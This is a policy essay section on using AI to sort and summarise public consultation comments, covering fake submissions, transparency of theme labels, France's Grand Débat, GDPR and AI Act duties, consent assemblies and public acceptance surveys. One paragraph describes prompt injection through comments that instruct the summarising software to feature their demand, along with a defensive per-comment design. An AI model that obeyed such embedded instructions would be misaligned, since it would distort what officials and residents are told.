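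Each copy of a campaign letter usually comes from a real person who chose to send it, whereas machine-written comments may all come from one person using a thousand names. A language model can word each comment differently, so software that looks for near-identical texts will miss them, and they may seem more varied than the letters in a real campaign.

Organisers can respond by checking identities, for example accepting one submission per verified phone number or address. This makes fake comments harder to submit, but it may also put off people who move often or who don't want their employer to know what they wrote. Organisers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of new accounts posting within an hour, but real groups sometimes produce these patterns too. If the porters all hear about the consultation at a shift change, they may send 30 similar comments in ten minutes.

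When most comments are real, even a low error rate can flag many of them by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 comments are fake, and the software flags 90% of the fakes and 2% of the real comments. Deleting everything it flags would remove 900 fake comments but also 380 real ones. It would be better to analyse the flagged comments separately, as the UK government's benefits trial did with responses from an online campaign, and to include them in the audit.

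The city can also make fake comments less useful by not treating the number of comments as a measure of public support. It can use the consultation to collect arguments and problems, and survey a random sample of residents to learn how many people share a view. Outsiders can't flood that sample because the city chooses whom to ask.

Some comments try to manipulate the model instead of the count. In a prompt injection, a comment contains hidden or open instructions to the software, such as an order to present its demand as the main finding. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their process still needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions. The risk is greatest when the model reads thousands of comments in one request, because a single comment could then affect the whole summary. If the software labels each comment separately, a successful injection will usually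 change only that comment's label.

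## What the public can inspect and contest in the data processing

Researchers can audit the comments a filter removed only if someone gives them access. A participant who thinks the software misclassified her comment needs a way to find it and someone with the authority to reclassify it. The law does little to help either of them, so much depends on what the organisers choose to record and publish.

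### Three overseers

In the invented city, participants, the council and outsiders can all oversee the processing. The participants are the 20,000 people who commented and the 50 assembly members. The council commissions the analysis and has to defend it. The outsiders, such as researchers, journalists and campaigners, have no part in the process.

These groups look for different mistakes. The porter wants to know what happened to her own comment. The council needs to check the supplier's work and its own staff's changes. A researcher looks for patterns that no participant could see alone, such as dictated comments ending up in the leftover category more often than typed ones.

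| | Participant | Council | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Her own, with its theme | All | All, without identifying details |
| Filter's rules and prompts | A plain description | The exact text | The exact text |
| Model | Its name and supplier | The exact version and settings | The same, and permission to run tests |
| Log of human changes | Changes that affect her comment | Every change and who made it | Every change and the reason for it |
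| Provenance | Links from her comment to sentences based on it | Links in both directions | Links in both directions |
| Reversing an exclusion | A form and a deadline for the reply | Power to order a correction | A way to report a pattern of errors |

Organisers can easily overlook the log of human changes because most attention goes to the model. Suppose the software creates a theme called "night service" and an official later merges it into "bus frequency" because it contains only 60 comments. Without a record of the merger, a researcher would attribute the official's choice to the software. Residents who choose the sources and prompts themselves also need the log to find out what happened afterwards.

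### What openness can cost

If the city published every comment, anyone could check the sorting, but people can often be recognised from what they write. If a baker mentions the street where she works and her son's disability, her neighbours will probably know who she is, and her employer may too.

Transport for London's *AI Public Disclosure Statement* tells respondents that the agency removes names, contact details and other identifying information before any AI tool analyses their comments. It also says that, from March 2026, the agency may use the anonymised comments in trials of AI-assisted analysis. Removing these details protects respondents' privacy, but if nobody can link a comment to the person who wrote it, that person can't find it and correct the theme assigned to it.

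The city could solve this by giving each person a random receipt number when they submit a comment, then publishing a list of receipt numbers and themes without the comments. The baker could look up her number, and approved researchers could read the full text under confidentiality rules.

A supplier may refuse to publish its code or prompts because competitors could copy them. The UK government built Consult itself and has published the code, but the tool sends consultation responses to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DSIT acknowledges that the model's decision-making is opaque. The Department for Transport's CAT also relies on a commercial platform, Google's Vertex AI.

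Outsiders can test a model without seeing inside it. A researcher could write 200 requests for a night bus, half in fluent English and half in broken English, and compare how often the software assigns the right theme to each group. The researcher would need only permission to run the test, which the city can write into the supplier's contract.

Suppliers also update and withdraw models, and Ohren and colleagues warn that the public has little oversight of how this happens. Even a careful organiser can fail to record which model it used. DSIT's record of Consult lists the model version as "2024-02-01" but labels it an API version, which identifies the interface that the software uses to send requests. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024, so researchers can't use the date to work out which release of the model analysed the responses.

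The city should save the original theme labels, along with the prompts, the model version and the date, so that researchers can check the labels against the comments even after the supplier has withdrawn the model. If a researcher repeated the analysis with a newer model that gave 5% of the city's comments a different theme, they would find 1,000 differences and could not tell which came from the update and which from an official's changes.

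### How France processed the Grand Débat

In the Grand Débat National of 2019, the French government published the online contributions but very little about how companies sorted them. President Macron launched the debate in response to the Gilets Jaunes (yellow vest) protests. The online questionnaire's 78 open questions drew about five million written answers.

The government hired the polling company OpinionWay to analyse the questionnaire under a public contract dating from 2015. OpinionWay passed the written answers to Qwam, a text-analysis company. According to the ESOMAR Foundation, OpinionWay had two and a half weeks after the debate closed to deliver the results. According to the Institut Montaigne, the national library and a digitisation company, Numen, scanned the notebooks in which people wrote by hand at their town halls, and other firms then classified the text.

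Official accounts conflicted on whether the companies had used AI. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government denied that the processing relied on AI. It said Qwam's software compared vocabulary so that human teams could pick out the most common proposals. But the official note on methods referred to artificial intelligence and deep learning.

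In the same answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government had pledged to be as transparent as possible by making contributions accessible. On 8 April 2019, the minister for digital affairs went further and promised on Twitter to publish all the data and methods. He wanted the settings of any proprietary software described precisely enough for researchers to check the work.

That promise was not kept, according to Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Pour plus de transparence dans l’analyse automatique des consultations ouvertes*. The official reports gave a list of categories for each question and the percentage of answers in each. They did not explain how the companies chose the categories or assigned answers to them, or show which category any individual answer was in. The note on methods mentioned systematic human checks but gave no measure of how well the checkers agreed.

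One question was how to represent different political views better. Of 118,356 contributions, 31.5% were blank and 20%, or 29% of the non-blank ones, went into a group for answers that were too rare or impossible to classify. On most questions, this group held between 15% and 30% of contributions. It could have contained both angry outbursts and original ideas, and outsiders couldn't tell which answers were in it.

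Bellet and colleagues tried to reproduce the results. They kept the official categories and used software to assign each answer to any category whose title it resembled closely enough. They tested four versions of this method, and in each they set the cutoff for resemblance so that the share of unclassified answers matched the official one.

None of the four versions came close to the official figures. On a question about whom people trust to represent them, the official analysis put 3.8% of answers in a category about voting and elections, while the versions put 22% to 31% there. The versions also disagreed with each other, putting anywhere from 4% to 32% of answers under civil society, compared with 1.4% in the official analysis. These results show that the figures depend heavily on the method, but they don't show which figure is right.

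The researchers' own reading of the answers is stronger evidence. On a question about who should offer people alternative solutions, they assigned 54.5% of answers to "public actors", compared with 43.4% in the official analysis, a difference of around 15,000 answers. They also found about 7,000 people who thought individuals should take responsibility. The official list had no category for this view, although it included categories with fewer answers.

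Other readers might draw the boundary of "public actors" differently, but the lack of a category for such a common view is harder to explain. Bellet and colleagues argue that nobody could validate the official results from the information available, though they do not question the companies' seriousness or impartiality.

Volunteers had started to read and label contributions themselves on a website called the Grande Annotation. forteza.fr's *Liste des projets pitchés lors du hackathon sur les données* (2019) describes a first analysis of their labels. The analysis won a prize at a hackathon on 23 March, before the minister made his promise. It aimed to show how human and machine readings differ, but nobody could compare the two sets of labels for each answer because the official ones were not public.

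Bellet and colleagues recommend volunteer labelling for future consultations. They also suggest letting participants report errors in how the software handled their contributions, then retraining the software on the corrections. Above all, they ask organisers to publish the category assigned to each contribution. For the Grand Débat, this could have been one extra column in the published data, or several for answers that fitted more than one category.

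The handwritten notebooks remained much harder to consult than the online answers, partly because they contained personal information. Ploux counts about 19,000 of them, from nearly half of France's municipalities. In March 2025, six years after the debate, the Assemblée nationale passed a resolution calling on the government to publish them.

### What data protection law offers

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has clearly made public, and a substantial public interest that has a basis in law and comes with safeguards.

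The regulation doesn't define "political opinions". A comment that attacks the mayor's transport policy probably reveals one, but a request for a bus at 4 a.m. may not. The city can't separate the two without reading the comments, and reading them already counts as processing, so treating them all as sensitive would be safest. Article 9 also doesn't specify how accurately the city has to summarise the comments.

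Article 15 may be more useful to the porter because it lets people get a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the theme attached to a named resident's comment is probably her personal data too, so she could ask to see it.

She may lose her right of access if the city can no longer identify her. Under Article 11, she can restore it by supplying information that identifies her, and a receipt number might be enough. But the right covers only her own data, so it wouldn't give her the prompts or show her how the software treated the other night workers.

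Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A review of the themes by city officials may not be enough to avoid this rule if they simply accepted whatever the software produced. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself because lenders relied on it heavily.

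The porter would still have to show a significant effect on her personally. That is harder for her than for someone refused a bank loan, because overlooking the night bus affects a whole group, and the council might have rejected the bus anyway. Article 22 is therefore unlikely to help when a filter drops a group's view. The UK loosened its version of the rule in 2025 and now keeps the tightest restrictions for significant decisions that use sensitive data such as political opinions.

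### Whether the AI Act covers these tools

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. In the category of democratic processes, it covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A tool that sorts comments on a transport plan does neither, so the list does not seem to cover it.

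The answer is less clear if the same software writes a briefing for voters before a local referendum. The software would probably stay off the list if the briefing was meant only to inform voters, but a slanted briefing might be hard to tell from one meant to influence them.

The duties for systems on this list were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay does not affect tools that are not on the list.

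Article 50 of the Act is more relevant to the city's briefing. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. If an official checks the briefing and the council takes responsibility for it, residents lose the right to be told that a model wrote it and may never find out, even though human review is meant to protect them.

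### The duty to consider what people send

UK courts require public bodies to consult fairly. The *Gunning* case (1985) produced four requirements, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley* (2014). A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them enough time. It must also conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

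This last requirement is the closest thing in UK law to a right against wrongful exclusion. If the briefing for councillors omits the night bus, they can hardly have considered the porters' case. But the requirement does not settle how much of the reading a council may leave to software. Ministers can already rely on summaries by their officials, so a council could argue that an AI summary is no different as long as it is fair and covers the important points.

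DSIT's record of Consult lists unresolved legal concerns about using AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". It reports that the team is working with lawyers on these concerns.

The porters would also need evidence. In England and Wales, people who want a court to review a decision normally have to apply promptly, and within three months at most. If the city publishes its list of themes four months after the vote, the porters may discover the omission too late to challenge it.

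### What a transparency record contains

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a standard format in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central government departments to publish these records but only encourages other public bodies to do so. If the invented city were in the UK, it could use the same software as a ministry without having to publish a record.

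The standard applies to tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* suggests asking whether a tool could affect people's procedural rights. A consultation filter plausibly affects them, because it helps determine whether decision-makers consider a response. However, departments can withhold information to protect commercial interests or stop people from gaming a tool.

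DSIT published its record of Consult in May 2025, while the tool was still in development. The record describes each step of the analysis and includes some unflattering results, so an outsider can learn a good deal about how the tool works. In an early test on three questions, Consult agreed with a senior policy adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, while two other advisers agreed with that adviser 70% to 73% of the time.

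The record can't show what happened in a particular consultation, though. To contest the result, the public has to use each department's existing complaints process. Departments must also complete their own data protection assessments, so a resident would have to ask the department that ran the consultation for a copy.

When the Department for Transport published its evaluation in December 2025, it had drafted a record for CAT but not yet released it. By then, CAT had analysed 200,000 responses, many of them in live consultations. The department did have a data protection assessment and privacy notices that mentioned AI. People can learn from those notices that software may process their comments, but not what it does with them.

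### Consent by assembly

Each person decides alone how to respond to a privacy notice. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies", in which a randomly selected group decides on everyone's behalf. They developed the idea mainly for cookie notices and AI training data, but the invented city could use an assembly for its archive of comments.

A regulator or company would first submit a written request explaining how it plans to use the data, why, and what effects this could have. Organisers would select members as they do for a citizens' assembly, but might also balance their attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from the company and independent experts, then discuss the purpose of the data use, which they could accept, accept with conditions or reject. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations with at least 75% support, letting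 individuals opt out, and calling a new assembly when technology or the law changes.

In one imagined case, a start-up wants to train an image generator on pictures that people uploaded to other companies' websites. The assembly refuses because users could not have foreseen this use when they agreed to share their data. The city would face a similar choice if its supplier asked to train a future model on the 20,000 comments. Contacting every commenter again might be impractical, and few people would study a long consent form.

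The proposal doesn't fit easily with the GDPR, which defines consent as an indication of the individual's own wishes. An assembly's vote can't provide the explicit consent that Article 9 requires for political opinions. Kyi and colleagues recognise this tension between group decisions and individual choice, and suggest that assemblies recommend defaults that each person can accept or change. They also suggest turning assemblies' decisions into codes of conduct under Article 40, monitored under Article 41, and raise the possibility of a new legal basis for collective consent.

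An assembly's refusal of the supplier's request would be much easier to carry out than an approval, because the city doesn't need anyone's consent to leave the comments alone. The city could promise now to obey a refusal. If the assembly approved the request, the city would still need the individuals' consent or another legal basis.

The 75% threshold can also produce a deadlock. In a 50-member assembly, a recommendation would need 38 votes, so if 30 members supported the training and 20 opposed it, neither side would have enough. Unless the city decided in advance that a deadlock means no training, a supplier that had already started could continue.

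Opting out protects only people who hear about the decision. It may matter most to small groups such as the night workers, whose comments are easier to trace to individuals. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, but that would add to the cost. Companies might also try to influence assembly members, so the proposal includes a neutral organiser.

Nobody has tested a consent assembly yet. An expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed the imagined cases for realism, and Kyi and colleagues call for empirical research. They cite a study in which people negotiating privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. But that study was about internet-connected devices, and agreeing on what happens to thousands of political comments may be much harder.

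### Conditions for oversight

The city could meet most of the three groups' needs without publishing anyone's name or opening the model itself. It would have to do the following:

- **Publish the theme of every comment against a receipt number.** In the Grand Débat, people could read the contributions but not see how the companies had classified them.
- **Save the original labels, prompts, exact model version and human changes.** The version given in Consult's record does not identify the model.
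- **Put audit rights in the contract before the work starts.** The French minister promised openness only after the companies had done the analysis.
- **Tell people about AI use even if staff review the text.** Article 50 of the AI Act may not require it.
- **Ask separately about any later use of the comments.** An assembly can refuse on everyone's behalf, but under the GDPR it can't give a person's explicit consent.
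- **Publish the themes and answer objections before the council votes.** Councillors can't conscientiously consider a night bus that they hear about afterwards.

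## Whether people accept the results and officials act on them

Public deliberation fails if few people agree to take part or if the council ignores what they say, even when the city publishes every theme and answers every objection. Experiments and surveys give some evidence on whether people would join. It is harder to find out what officials do with the results, because governments often don't record it.

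### An invitation that mentions AI

Suppose the invented city tells residents chosen by lot that AI will summarise their discussions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested how people react to this kind of information. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 12 tasks, including recruiting people, choosing topics, processing information and arguments, and moderating and facilitating discussions. Each respondent read six descriptions, three about AI and three about humans. For example, some people read that AI tools "can summarize contributions and information to help participants gain an overview", while others read the same sentence about human moderators. After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining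 such a session from 1 to 7 and answered five questions about its quality, including whether they trusted the process.

Giving a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points and perceived quality by 0.29. The effect on interest is statistically clear (95% confidence interval: 0.26 to 0.34) but small, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

The size of this penalty depended on what people already thought of AI. The table shows how the penalty changed with each extra point on a seven-point attitude scale. A plus sign means a smaller penalty.

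| Attitude or experience | Interest in joining | Perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| AI is risky | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| AI can have human qualities, such as humour | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Uses AI often | +0.03 | No clear effect |

A resident who is two points more worried about AI than average, but typical in other ways, would lose 0.56 points of interest, compared with 0.04 for someone two points less worried than average. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide, with people who distrust AI staying away. They add that the divide does not follow familiar lines such as education, but they tested whether education affected interest in deliberation overall, not whether it changed how much the use of AI reduced that interest.

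Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises, maps arguments or combines opinions, the tasks that AI drafting and sorting depend on. They rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned this comparison between tasks, so it needs replicating.

The experiment measured interest but not attendance. The city could measure attendance by mentioning AI in half of its letters and telling the other recipients about it when they reply, before they commit. If 5% of people reply to the letter without AI and 4% to the letter that mentions it, the city would need to send about 13,500 letters in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The city could also ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and use the answers to make sure the assembly includes sceptics.

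### Help with a decision or the decision itself

In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs international surveys about AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. The first three rows of the table show how respondents would most like their community to make decisions.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI helps them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
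| A human decides on their behalf | 8.4% |
| An AI decides on their behalf | 3.7% |
| Comfortable with an AI representing their arguments | 26.6% |
| Comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| Use AI to find common ground "whenever it might be useful" | 38.0% |
| Make common ground found by AI the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |

When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed with the explanation that humans are the ones affected, so "we are the ones who make the decision, not the AI". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews an earlier German experiment by Starke and Lünich, which found that people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than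 when it replaced them.

The most popular idea was a personalised AI report on how a decision would affect the respondent's household, which 77.2% said would make them more likely to take part. Respondents mainly wanted information, so a good council leaflet might work too. To write the report, the AI would need personal details such as where someone lives and when they work, and some people might like the idea less if the question mentioned this.

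Respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey preferred AI help to human help with decisions about local services, by 46.7% to 35.8%. This seems to contradict the German results, but the samples were very different. The Project recruited people through Prolific, 67% of them were under 35, and it warns that the survey is not a representative poll. The questions also differed. A resident may want a chatbot to explain the transport plan to her but not to summarise her neighbours' arguments.

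### After people have tried it

Most people who answer surveys about AI in deliberation have never taken part in a deliberation that used it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who surveyed people in Germany, acknowledge that experience might make respondents more favourable. Participants in the Habermas Machine study, who read real AI statements, preferred them to statements written by human mediators. Sharoff contrasts the two studies and points out that the German survey did not test actual AI outputs.

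Both results could hold in the same city. The Habermas Machine's ratings come only from people who agreed to join the experiment, so they can't show how many others would have refused. Members of an assembly could be very satisfied with its AI tools partly because people who were sceptical of the tools didn't reply to their invitations.

Rating a statement highly is easier than accepting a decision that goes against you. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) examines the latter, often called losers' consent, among people who took part in an AI-supported decision process through interviews, voting or both. Participants' willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Some found it reassuring to see how others had voted. One asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass", and another admitted to questioning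 the process only when the proposal failed.

These comments can't show how many people would accept a real loss, but the requests are easy to meet. If the city's assembly rejects the night bus, the porters should at least get the vote count and the main reasons.

### Few comments and fewer answers

In the Global Dialogue, 48.7% of respondents said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found some support for this pessimism when it compared three government consultations on AI policy and looked for evidence that officials had used the comments.

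| Consultation | Comments | What the government showed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024, on AI models that anyone can download | 326 | An official said the agency had "listened to concerns", but its report did not show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia, 2024, on a national AI roadmap | 73 | The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the deadline and said that comments had improved it, but the structure and content stayed the same |
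| Australia, 2023, on responsible AI | 510 | An interim response five months later linked concerns to actions, including a temporary expert group |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which replied to points from individual submissions. The lack of a record doesn't prove that officials ignored people. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and added the relevant ones, but it did not mark the changes, so commenters could not check.

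AI would have made little difference in Colombia. At five minutes each, one official could have read all 73 comments in about six hours.

### What Canada heard

Canada used AI to analyse a much larger consultation on its national AI strategy in October 2025. The consultation drew more than 11,000 submissions, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The innovation ministry built its own software, which used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes.

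The ministry reported that people had checked the process at several stages and that the process categorised at least 90% of responses successfully, but it did not explain how it defined success. BetaKit observes that many of the conclusions matched what the AI minister and the prime minister had already advocated. The ministry's summary left out how many people held each view, so nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the public agreed with the ministers or the ministry gave more weight to comments that did.

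The government also used AI to summarise 32 papers and reports from its expert advisers. It published the originals in full, so Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, could compare them with the official summary. The experts argued that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into successful companies, and some blamed slow government procurement and delayed funding. The official summary gave every policy area similar priority and left out much of the criticism. Geist used two chatbots to summarise the reports, so some of the contrast may come from his own tools. Readers can check his claims against the experts' papers, but nobody can make the same comparison for the public's answers because the government did not publish them.

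Even a perfect summary would only have told Canadians what the government heard. They would still have needed a separate reply explaining which suggestions the government accepted and why it rejected the others.

### Staff who can question a supplier

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that public institutions are the weak point. Many have no staff who can evaluate AI, so they write loose specifications that suppliers interpret as they like. Contracts contain promises that nobody can enforce, and institutions often give up their audit rights or barely use them.

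Weinberg recommends hiring people who understand AI and auditing each tool before renewing its contract. Organisers should also let participants correct AI summaries before decision-makers see them. Independent testers should check that a tool preserves dissenting and rare views about as well as human analysts do, and governments should not use tools that fail this test.

That standard may be too low for very rare views. Human analysts who read only a sample would probably miss any mention of the night bus, so a tool that also missed it could pass unless the test deliberately included such views.

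Weinberg's diagnosis is plausible but relies largely on reasoning and invented examples, without figures on how often public bodies give up their audit rights. Canada's experience also suggests that expertise is not enough, since the ministry had staff who could build a system around several language models but still published too little for outsiders to evaluate the results. Somebody also has to require skilled staff to publish what they find out about a tool's performance.

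### Decisions in Britain and California

Automated processing can greatly change what a government believes the public wants. In a British consultation on smoking and vaping in October 2023, officials removed 90,835 of 118,756 submissions as fraudulent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. All but two of the removed submissions opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the rest supported them. If officials had counted every submission, support would have been about 19%.

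The government banned single-use vapes in June 2025, and a wider law on tobacco and vaping followed in April 2026. The filter removed a misleading reason to drop the ban, but this doesn't show that the public's answers caused the ban. The case also offers little evidence about fraud that is harder to detect, because the fake submissions had heavily duplicated wording and came from a small cluster of internet addresses.

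California has come closer to giving officials a duty to respond. Weinberg lists the state's online programme, Engaged California, among those that use language models to combine contributions. In May 2026 the state invited all residents to discuss AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* that a smaller group would then discuss the ideas live and that a final report would follow.

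*California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes an executive order of 21 May under which state agencies "shall incorporate, to the extent practicable, the findings". The governor committed agencies to using the findings before anyone knew what they would be. But an agency can decide that using a finding is not practicable, and the quoted sentence does not require it to give reasons or meet a deadline.

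The state announced the report on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the ideas with the most support were making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None of these is specifically about jobs, so an agency that retrains workers may find little in them to act on. It is too early to know what agencies will do.

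The programme's first project, after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, has had more time to produce results. More than 900 people affected by the fires compared 19 policy options. In the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), people involved in the project claim that the resulting plan is influencing decisions on underground power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. But officials might well have chosen such measures after a fire anyway. To support the claim, the state would need to show which decisions changed because of the plan.

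Weinberg suggests that AI could compare recommendations with later decisions and publish the matches, with independent auditors involved. This would make it easier to notice when officials had done nothing, though a match would not prove that they had listened. A written reply would be more useful. Before its assembly meets, the invented city could promise to answer every recommendation within three months and give reasons for each rejection. The council would still be free to refuse the night bus.

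### When the assembly goes home

Some political scientists think democracy is better strengthened through lasting groups such as unions, parties and religious congregations than through one-off deliberations. They argue that people form their political views with others, learn to compromise when they know they will have to bargain again, and accept defeat more easily if they have a realistic chance of winning later. An assembly of 50 strangers has no such shared future. If the council quietly drops the night bus after a year, the assembly's members will have gone home, while a hospital workers' union could still campaign against the councillors responsible.

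Defenders of assemblies can reply that organised groups are slow and leave people out. Tessler and colleagues cite Robinson's history of how Americans settled the rules for allocating donated kidneys, in which people felt heard but the process took 20 years. Other accounts put it at about ten years, which is still a long time. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 responses to an open call came from academia and only three from civil society organisations, so an open call does not automatically reach people without connections either. A lottery and active outreach can bring in people who belong to no organised group.

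This reply justifies holding the assembly, but it doesn't explain who will put pressure on the council afterwards. Once the software and its reviewers have identified the 60 people who asked for a night bus, the city could ask each of them for permission to put them in touch with one another. They could then form a group and press the council themselves.
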